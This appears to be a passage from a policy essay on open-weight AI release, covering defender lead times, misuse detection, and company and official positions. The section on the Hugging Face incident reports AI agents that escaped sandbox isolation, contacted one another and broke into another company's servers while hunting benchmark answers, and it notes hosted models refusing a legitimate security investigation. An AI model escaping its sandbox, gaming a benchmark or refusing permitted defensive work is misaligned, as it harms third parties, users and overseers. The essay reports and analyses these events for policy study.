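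The defenders' lead therefore ended at different times for different attackers. Attackers who could get past Fable 5's safeguards had access to a model of the same class after 63 days, though with interruptions. Others had to wait for another model, and the first open-weight model to come close on a published test of exploits was GLM-5.3, in August.

This puts the arrival of a comparable open model about three to seven weeks before the end of the 168-day window. The partners' actual lead was somewhat longer than the table suggests, because many of them had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement. Counting another three or four weeks for that early use could bring their lead over users of open-weight models close to 168 days. The near match can't confirm the calculation, because the 168 days came from a game with only two software flaws, and Glasswing partners had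 found more than 10,000 serious ones by late May.

Anthropic predicted on June 2 that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. One Chinese company came close, at least on that test, within three months. The copy of GPT-2 appeared after 189 days, so in both cases the original developer's lead lasted months rather than years. Two cases can't establish a rate, and the two aren't closely comparable, because GPT-2's copy came from people who set out to reproduce it, while GLM-5.3 was a commercial competitor.

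Glasswing clearly gave Mozilla time, and Mozilla used it. The evidence of a benefit is weaker for maintainers of smaller projects, who received reports of flaws faster than they could fix them. A longer window might have helped them, but so might money for staff to review and test patches. Early access also had commercial value for the large companies, since a firm that repairs its products faster than its rivals gains an advantage even if no attack comes.

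### An intrusion by a model that nobody had released

On the weekend of July 11–12, AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. They copied some private data and obtained credentials for several internal systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it.

Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must turn a software flaw into a working attack to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the main intrusion to a research model that the company never meant to release. OpenAI had run the test with reduced safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

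The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They found flaws in software that OpenAI used to install programs on the test machines, which let them reach the internet and leave messages for one another. Agents that were stuck on their tasks began to search other companies' systems for the answers. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and those tasks made up 93% of the ones mentioned in the agents' messages during the incident.

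Most of the agents already had the correct answer. They had read online that the benchmark also checked how a model found it, so they kept looking for a way to pass that check. OpenAI's own version of the benchmark had no such check, and breaking into Hugging Face did not improve the agents' scores.

### How Hugging Face investigated

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the attack from the defender's side. The company's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion. Its team then wanted AI agents to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 actions.

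The team first tried hosted models from commercial providers, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Running the model locally also meant that the stolen credentials in the log were not sent outside the company. Hugging Face did not name the providers, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the blocked models as Claude Opus and Fable.

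This is direct evidence on the friction that safeguards cause for defenders, which Commey lists as unmeasured. His formula applies that friction to open weights, but at Hugging Face it affected the hosted models, and the defenders used a downloaded model, GLM-5.2, to read the log. GLM-5.2 was some months behind the best closed models in hacking, but that hardly mattered for this task. It was an adequate substitute, and perhaps more useful than a stronger model that refused.

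Programs that give trusted defenders fewer restrictions did not help Hugging Face in time. OpenAI (2026) says it added Hugging Face to its trusted-access program only after learning that its own models were responsible for the intrusion. Anthropic had a similar program by May, but a company benefits only if it is approved before an attack. The three levels of access that Anthropic introduced in October also require an application.

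Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it, but says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Commey suggests two ways to prepare. An operator of critical infrastructure could keep a tested model, published or not, on its own machines. Or a provider could offer an emergency mode for identified investigators, limited to one case, with isolated workspaces and records that nobody can secretly alter.

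Either arrangement would have met Hugging Face's need without open weights. But each has to be set up in advance, while Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 without asking anyone because Z.ai had already published it. The advantage was also unusually large for Hugging Face because it has the hardware and staff to run a large model. A hospital under attack would probably have needed outside help. This one incident can't show how much open weights speed up investigations in general, because nobody has measured how quickly a hosted model would have finished the same analysis without its filters, or how often such refusals happen.

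### Why open release would not have prevented the attack

The attack came from a model that existed only inside OpenAI and that the company never intended to publish, so the harm occurred without outsiders having access to it. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 in mid-June, before the attack, so Hugging Face could have used it to search its own software. That search might have found the flaws that the agents exploited.

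OpenAI's own controls were more directly relevant. The company estimates that its current monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, but it had not applied such monitoring to these tests. In OpenAI's experiments after the incident, running a model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

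That last result is a reason to be cautious about publishing models with this ability, because anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the instructions and software that made the model behave better. OpenAI expects other models, including open-weight ones, to reach comparable ability soon.

The incident also shows that keeping a model private carries risk. Developers test models internally under every release policy, so this risk doesn't favor one policy over another. The shutdown of Fable 5 in June, by contrast, could happen only to a hosted model. Commey's baseline leaves out any one-time loss from a failure of controlled access, whether through a break-in at the provider, political interference or a widespread outage. When he varied that loss, controlled access was the best policy in 25.8% of cases where the loss was in the lowest quarter of its range and 12.7% where it was in the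 highest.

### Misuse that leaves a record and misuse that does not

Nobody had ordered an attack on Hugging Face, but the company did not know this at first. When it published its first account, it could not tell whether the attacker had used a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Forlini that the company thought it had caught the attack before the people who started it became involved (*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, 2026).

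OpenAI identified the source because it had records of what its models had done. It began investigating after an alert about its own systems on July 19 and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. If someone had run a downloaded model on rented machines, no developer would have had such records, and Hugging Face might still not know which model was responsible.

Providers of hosted models can detect and report misuse in this way, but they still miss things. In late May, more than six weeks before the intrusion, an OpenAI team noticed agents reaching the internet against the rules, but the people who later handled the security response did not know how serious this was. Downloaded models usually have no provider who could notice misuse.

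The number of known cases therefore depends on how often someone discovers misuse as well as on how often it happens:

known cases = actual cases × share that someone detects and traces to a model

Suppose that criminals carry out 100 attacks with hosted models and 300 with downloaded open-weight models, and that investigators trace 40% of the first group and 5% of the second. The public record then contains 40 cases of hosted misuse and 15 of open-weight misuse. Hosted models look nearly three times as dangerous, although attackers used them a third as often.

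Counts can also mislead because providers don't all report the same things. One may publish every attempt its filters blocked, including many that would never have harmed anyone, while another may not disclose a successful attack that embarrasses it. Without knowing these differences, nobody can correct the totals by applying a fixed multiplier.

The record on GPT-2 contains little misuse, but it has the same problem. OpenAI could look for discussion of the model on public forums, but it could not see what people did with copies on their own computers. Weiss's comments appeared on a government website as if members of the public had written them, and people found out they hadn't because he told them.

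A fairer comparison would start with attacks instead of models. Investigators could take a sample of incidents, including those that victims report privately, and try to establish whether the attacker used AI and, if so, which model. They would need a way to identify a model from the traces it leaves on a victim's systems. Hugging Face could not identify the model in its own case from more than 17,000 recorded actions.

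## What companies, researchers and officials argue

Because the public record of misuse is incomplete, much of the debate over open weights relies on what companies, researchers and officials say they believe. Their statements are evidence too, but weaker evidence when the speaker would have said the same thing regardless of the facts.

### How much an interested party's claim tells a listener

Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if it costs the speaker nothing and doesn't commit anyone to anything. It can still be informative when the speaker and the listener want the same outcome. When their interests differ, the speaker may say the same thing whatever the truth is, and the listener then learns nothing. The rule for updating a belief makes this exact:

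odds after the statement = odds before × (chance of the statement if the claim is true / chance of the statement if it is false)

Suppose a minister thinks there is a 50% chance that publishing a capable hacking model helps defenders more than attackers. A company that sells chips to the model's users might have a 95% chance of saying so if it were true and a 90% chance if it were false, so its claim should raise the minister's estimate only to 51%. But if a company that makes its money from open models warned that a release was dangerous, the minister might judge the warning four times as likely if the danger were real as if it were not. The warning would then raise a 50% estimate of the danger to 80%.

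Companies often have several interests, so a claim that hurts one interest may serve another. The rule also applies only to claims accepted on the speaker's word, since listeners can check reasons and measurements themselves, whoever supplies them.

### The July 2026 letter

The best-known statement in favor of open models is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated July 24. It began with 25 signatories (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). Google and OpenAI joined within days, and 235 companies had signed by August 2 (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

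The signatories' main security argument is that attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and respond to attacks. They add that outsiders can't see how closed models fail, and that relying on a few such models creates single points of failure. They admit that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they think a ban is the wrong response.

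Forlini (2026) argues in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that everyone who spoke against a ban had a business reason to prevent it. The table lists the most obvious interests, including Anthropic's, which favors a ban.

| Company | Position on the letter | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Led it | More customers for its chips, especially as OpenAI and Anthropic develop their own |
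| Microsoft, Amazon | Signed | More demand for cloud computing |
| Replit, which builds products on others' models | Signed | Cheaper models that it can adapt |
| OpenAI | Signed late | Less government control over releases, but more competition for its closed models |
| Anthropic | Did not sign | Fewer cheap rivals to its closed models |

OpenAI's signature is an example of cheap talk. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. After OpenAI signed, The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* mentioned claims that OpenAI was still lobbying against these models.

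The argument that defenders need open models is strongest when they can't use hosted ones, as when safeguards blocked Hugging Face's investigators. But defenders can also get comparable models through less restricted hosted access or defender-first release, so their need doesn't by itself justify giving the same models to everyone.

The signatories' claim therefore depends on how much protection wide participation adds beyond what selected defenders provide. They would have reason to reconsider if, after several capable models became public, maintainers outside the selected programs fixed flaws no faster and attacks on their software increased.

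### Anthropic's reply

On July 27, Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He denied ever seeking a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He said that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop misuse, because few of those likely to misuse them are legitimate American businesses.

He also proposed that the United States keep advanced chips from China, deter the large-scale copying of American models, and require safety tests for all models above a certain level of capability, whether open or closed.

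As Amodei points out, his rejection of a ban goes against Anthropic's commercial interest, since a ban would shield American companies from competition. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) put the company's value at $965 billion in May and reported that it planned to sell shares to the public. However, he was answering accusations that had damaged Anthropic's reputation, and chip controls and action against copying would slow many of the same competitors.

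Support for testing is a somewhat better signal because the tests would bind Anthropic too. In Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a bill that required independent tests every six months and let the state sue companies that didn't comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions. But a large company can afford such tests more easily than a small rival.

Amodei disputed the signatories' claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a defense would take years. His position therefore depends on the balance between offense and defense in each field. If controlled trials found that novices with an unrestricted model did no better than novices with web search, or if defenses became much faster to produce, he would have reason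 to accept the release of more capable models.

Amodei did not say what should happen to an open-weight model that fails a test. A company can still sell a hosted model that fails by adding filters, but users can remove an open model's safeguards. A test that treats both equally could therefore prevent the release of the most capable open models, even if its rules never refer to openness. In August, the blogger Scott Alexander complained in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that Amodei had left readers to draw this conclusion themselves. The question became pressing that month, when Z.ai released GLM-5.3.

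When the government took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline in June, the company objected that the same capability was widely available elsewhere, including in GPT-5.5. The Next Web compared this with the case for open weights, that restrictions take a capability only from people who follow the rules. The comparison is fair on marginal risk, but Anthropic's models were hosted, so the company could still monitor or withdraw them.

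### Whom can a provider cut off?

Mozilla signed the letter, and its chief technology officer explained why in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* Krikorian (2026) argues that a company can revoke access only for its own customers, and that the dangerous people in Amodei's argument were never customers.

CBS News reports that Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, then banned and reported the accounts. Some dangerous users are therefore customers, at least until they are caught, so Krikorian's claim is too strong. It is more convincing for sophisticated adversaries, who can use other models. His argument depends on how many people would give up after losing their account. Investigators could follow up on banned users to find out how many moved to open-weight models.

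Krikorian also suggests that the loudest safety arguments came when cheap models began to threaten closed companies' profits. But he dates the dispute to 2023, when Amodei warned Congress that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path". That was well before the recent fall in prices. Amodei's consistency is some evidence that he believes the warning, though Anthropic was already selling closed models in 2023.

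### What officials say about Chinese models

Officials' statements are better evidence of what a government may do than of how dangerous a model is. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, but Axios noted that the United States had no detailed safety standards for its own models. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, warned that safety rules could protect the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models.

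US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer described Chinese distillation, training a model on another model's outputs, as a form of theft. The letter's signatories want the law to distinguish unlawful copying from ordinary distillation, which developers use widely. Otherwise, restrictions might apply to models that companies developed independently.

How much a crackdown would slow Chinese developers depends on how much of their progress comes from the outputs of American models. If they lost access to those outputs and still stayed only a few months behind, Greer's complaint might still be legally valid, but acting on it would be unlikely to widen the gap much.

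### Alternatives to full release

In 2023, Seger and colleagues made one of the strongest cases against publishing the most capable models, partly because they accepted that openness had usually been good for software. They argued that AI might be different because safeguards can be removed and it is difficult to get everyone to install a fix. They added that publication shows attackers weaknesses they would not easily have found, and that finding and fixing a model's faults takes more time and money than fixing ordinary software.

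They also argued that developers could provide many of the benefits of openness by other means, such as giving researchers and auditors special access and giving the public more say in how companies develop and govern AI. Whether a release looks beneficial therefore depends on which alternative it is compared with. Suppose that publishing a model brings benefits of 100 and harm of 60, while hosted access that allows fine-tuning brings benefits of 80 and harm of 15. Publication has a net benefit of 40, which is better than keeping the model secret but worse than the hosted service's 65.

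Thinking Machines, an open-weight developer, has since reached a similar view. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* concludes that "releasing weights indiscriminately is not a safe path forward". The company would give defenders access first, then offer monitored use and fine-tuning, and publish the weights only if the evidence supported it. This position goes partly against the company's interest, but it also sells Tinker, a hosted fine-tuning service of the kind it recommends as an intermediate stage.

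Before releasing its Inkling models, Thinking Machines trained versions that complied with harmful requests and compared them with existing open-weight models. It found no material added risk. This is a better test than checking whether the original models refuse such requests, but as with any test of marginal risk, the baseline shifts as other open-weight models are released. The company has not yet decided what evidence should move a model from one stage to the next.

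The case for alternatives to open release depends on how much of its benefit they can deliver. Hugging Face's experience counts against them, because the company had no suitable access when it needed it. If providers could reliably approve investigators within an hour and protect their data, there would be less reason to publish a dangerous model to help defenders. Repeated failures would give Seger and colleagues reason to put more weight on openness.

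### Concentration of power

In a Carnegie Council podcast in March 2024, Elizabeth Seger, the 2023 paper's lead author, said that closed models leave a few companies in control of a very profitable technology, while open ones may give control to malicious people. She had heard the argument that an extremely dangerous model would be easier to regulate if only three or four companies had it, but she doubted it.

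Her answer was to apply strict tests only to the most advanced models. The largest companies could afford the tests, and smaller developers would remain free to compete. She also noted that many benefits of openness require training code and documentation, not just weights. A company could therefore keep its weights private and still publish a lot that would help outsiders hold it accountable.

Konwinski (2026) puts the case for openness more strongly in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He argues that even thoughtful people at leading companies should not decide alone who gets access to a basic technology, because "good intentions are not a governance system". He co-founded Databricks, which signed the letter. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* adds that uncertain risks can become an excuse for keeping open models permanently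 behind, which would leave users dependent on a few paid services. The Cato Institute, a think tank, considers restrictions on openness a greater danger than open models, but it offers little evidence on security and wrongly attributes the Hugging Face intrusion to Claude.

Open weights limit a company's power only if open models meet enough of its customers' needs that they can do without its best model. Seger said in Hear This Idea's *Elizabeth Seger on Open Source AI* that if most of the value lies in models costing billions, a smaller open model will hardly affect the leading companies. Konwinski would have reason to doubt that open weights limit companies' power if closed providers imposed worse terms and their customers stayed anyway.

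### What signatures and workshops can measure

The number of companies that signed the letter grew from 25 to 235, but this doesn't measure what share of the industry agrees with it. Only supporters could sign, and they all had to accept the same text, whichever part mattered to them. A separate petition by more than 1,100 AI employees has the same limits, and concerned the pace of AI development, not open weights.

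Seger reported informally in mid-2024 that most people at the expert workshops she attended agreed that someone might one day build a model that should not be available to download, but disagreed about when. She gave no counts or standard question wording, and people readily agree that something is conceivable. A more useful survey would describe a particular model, such as one that lets a tenth of novices complete a dangerous laboratory procedure, and ask a random sample of experts whether its developer should publish it.

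### Accepting misuse to reduce a larger risk

Alexander reports that most AI safety organizations have stayed neutral on open weights, although one might expect people who fear losing control of AI to oppose them. There is even an argument for publishing some models that would help amateurs make biological weapons.

COVID-19 killed around 30 million people. If publishing such models raised the yearly chance of an equally deadly pandemic by 0.1 percentage points, it would cause an expected 30,000 deaths a year, or 150,000 over five years. Suppose that losing control of AI would kill all 8 billion people. Publication would then save lives on balance if it reduced the chance of losing control by more than about 1 in 50,000. It might do so by letting outside researchers examine and alter the models, and by showing more people what AI can do.

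Thinking Machines gives some support for this. It credits open weights with the discovery that a model's refusals depend largely on its first few words of output, which explains why refusals are so easy to remove. But Seger pointed out that research on the inner workings of models mostly uses smaller ones, and that vetted researchers could get the weights of larger ones privately. Publication could also raise the risk of a loss of control by spreading methods that speed up AI development. If it raised that risk by 1 in 50,000, the expected deaths would double.

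The argument thus depends on an effect too small to measure directly, but researchers could at least count the important safety findings that required a large published model. The case for release would also fail once a model could greatly speed up AI research, or copy itself and keep running without human help, because publishing it would then add directly to the danger.

### Waiting for a first small disaster

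Alexander expects open weights to become too dangerous eventually, but he would not spend political effort on a ban now. He thinks the public resists precautions until something goes wrong, then reacts strongly. He therefore argues that campaigners should press for early action only if acting after the first small disaster would be too late.

He thinks it would be too late for a takeover by a superintelligent AI, which would hide its intentions until it was ready. He argues that misuse by criminals would grow more gradually. AI will make biological attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and an attack that killed two people would be enough to make governments act. He notes that the median number of deaths in recorded biological attacks by non-state groups is zero. People who download a model can use it but can't easily turn it into a much stronger one,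 because that takes too much computing power.

Alexander acknowledges the strongest objection, which is that biological attacks are so rare and AI improves so fast that no small disaster may come first. A simple formula shows when this matters:

chance of a warning = 1 − e^(−a × T)

Here a is the number of attacks a year that investigators would link to AI, and T is the number of years between slight and extreme danger. With one such attack every two years and a one-year gap, the chance of a warning is 39%. If AI doubled the number of attempts, as Alexander thinks it might, the chance would be 63%. With a four-year gap and no increase in attempts, it would be 86%. Hacking is so common that a warning is almost certain, which makes his argument much stronger for cyberattacks than for biology.

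A warning must also come early enough for people to respond. A ban after the first disaster could not take back models already published, so waiting is safe only if those models can't cause a larger one. If Amodei is right that biological defenses take years, a few months' warning would not be enough.

Governments may not always wait for a disaster before acting. The US government's June order against Fable 5 followed a suspected weakness, not an attack, though it could work only because the model was hosted. Waiting could also hurt supporters of open weights. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* warns that a single major misuse could turn the public against openness altogether, and a ban passed in a panic might cover far more models than a threshold agreed beforehand.

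Alexander's view would be hard to defend for biology if tests showed novices going from slight improvement to reliable success within a year. Researchers could check this by repeating the same laboratory trial with each new generation of open-weight models.
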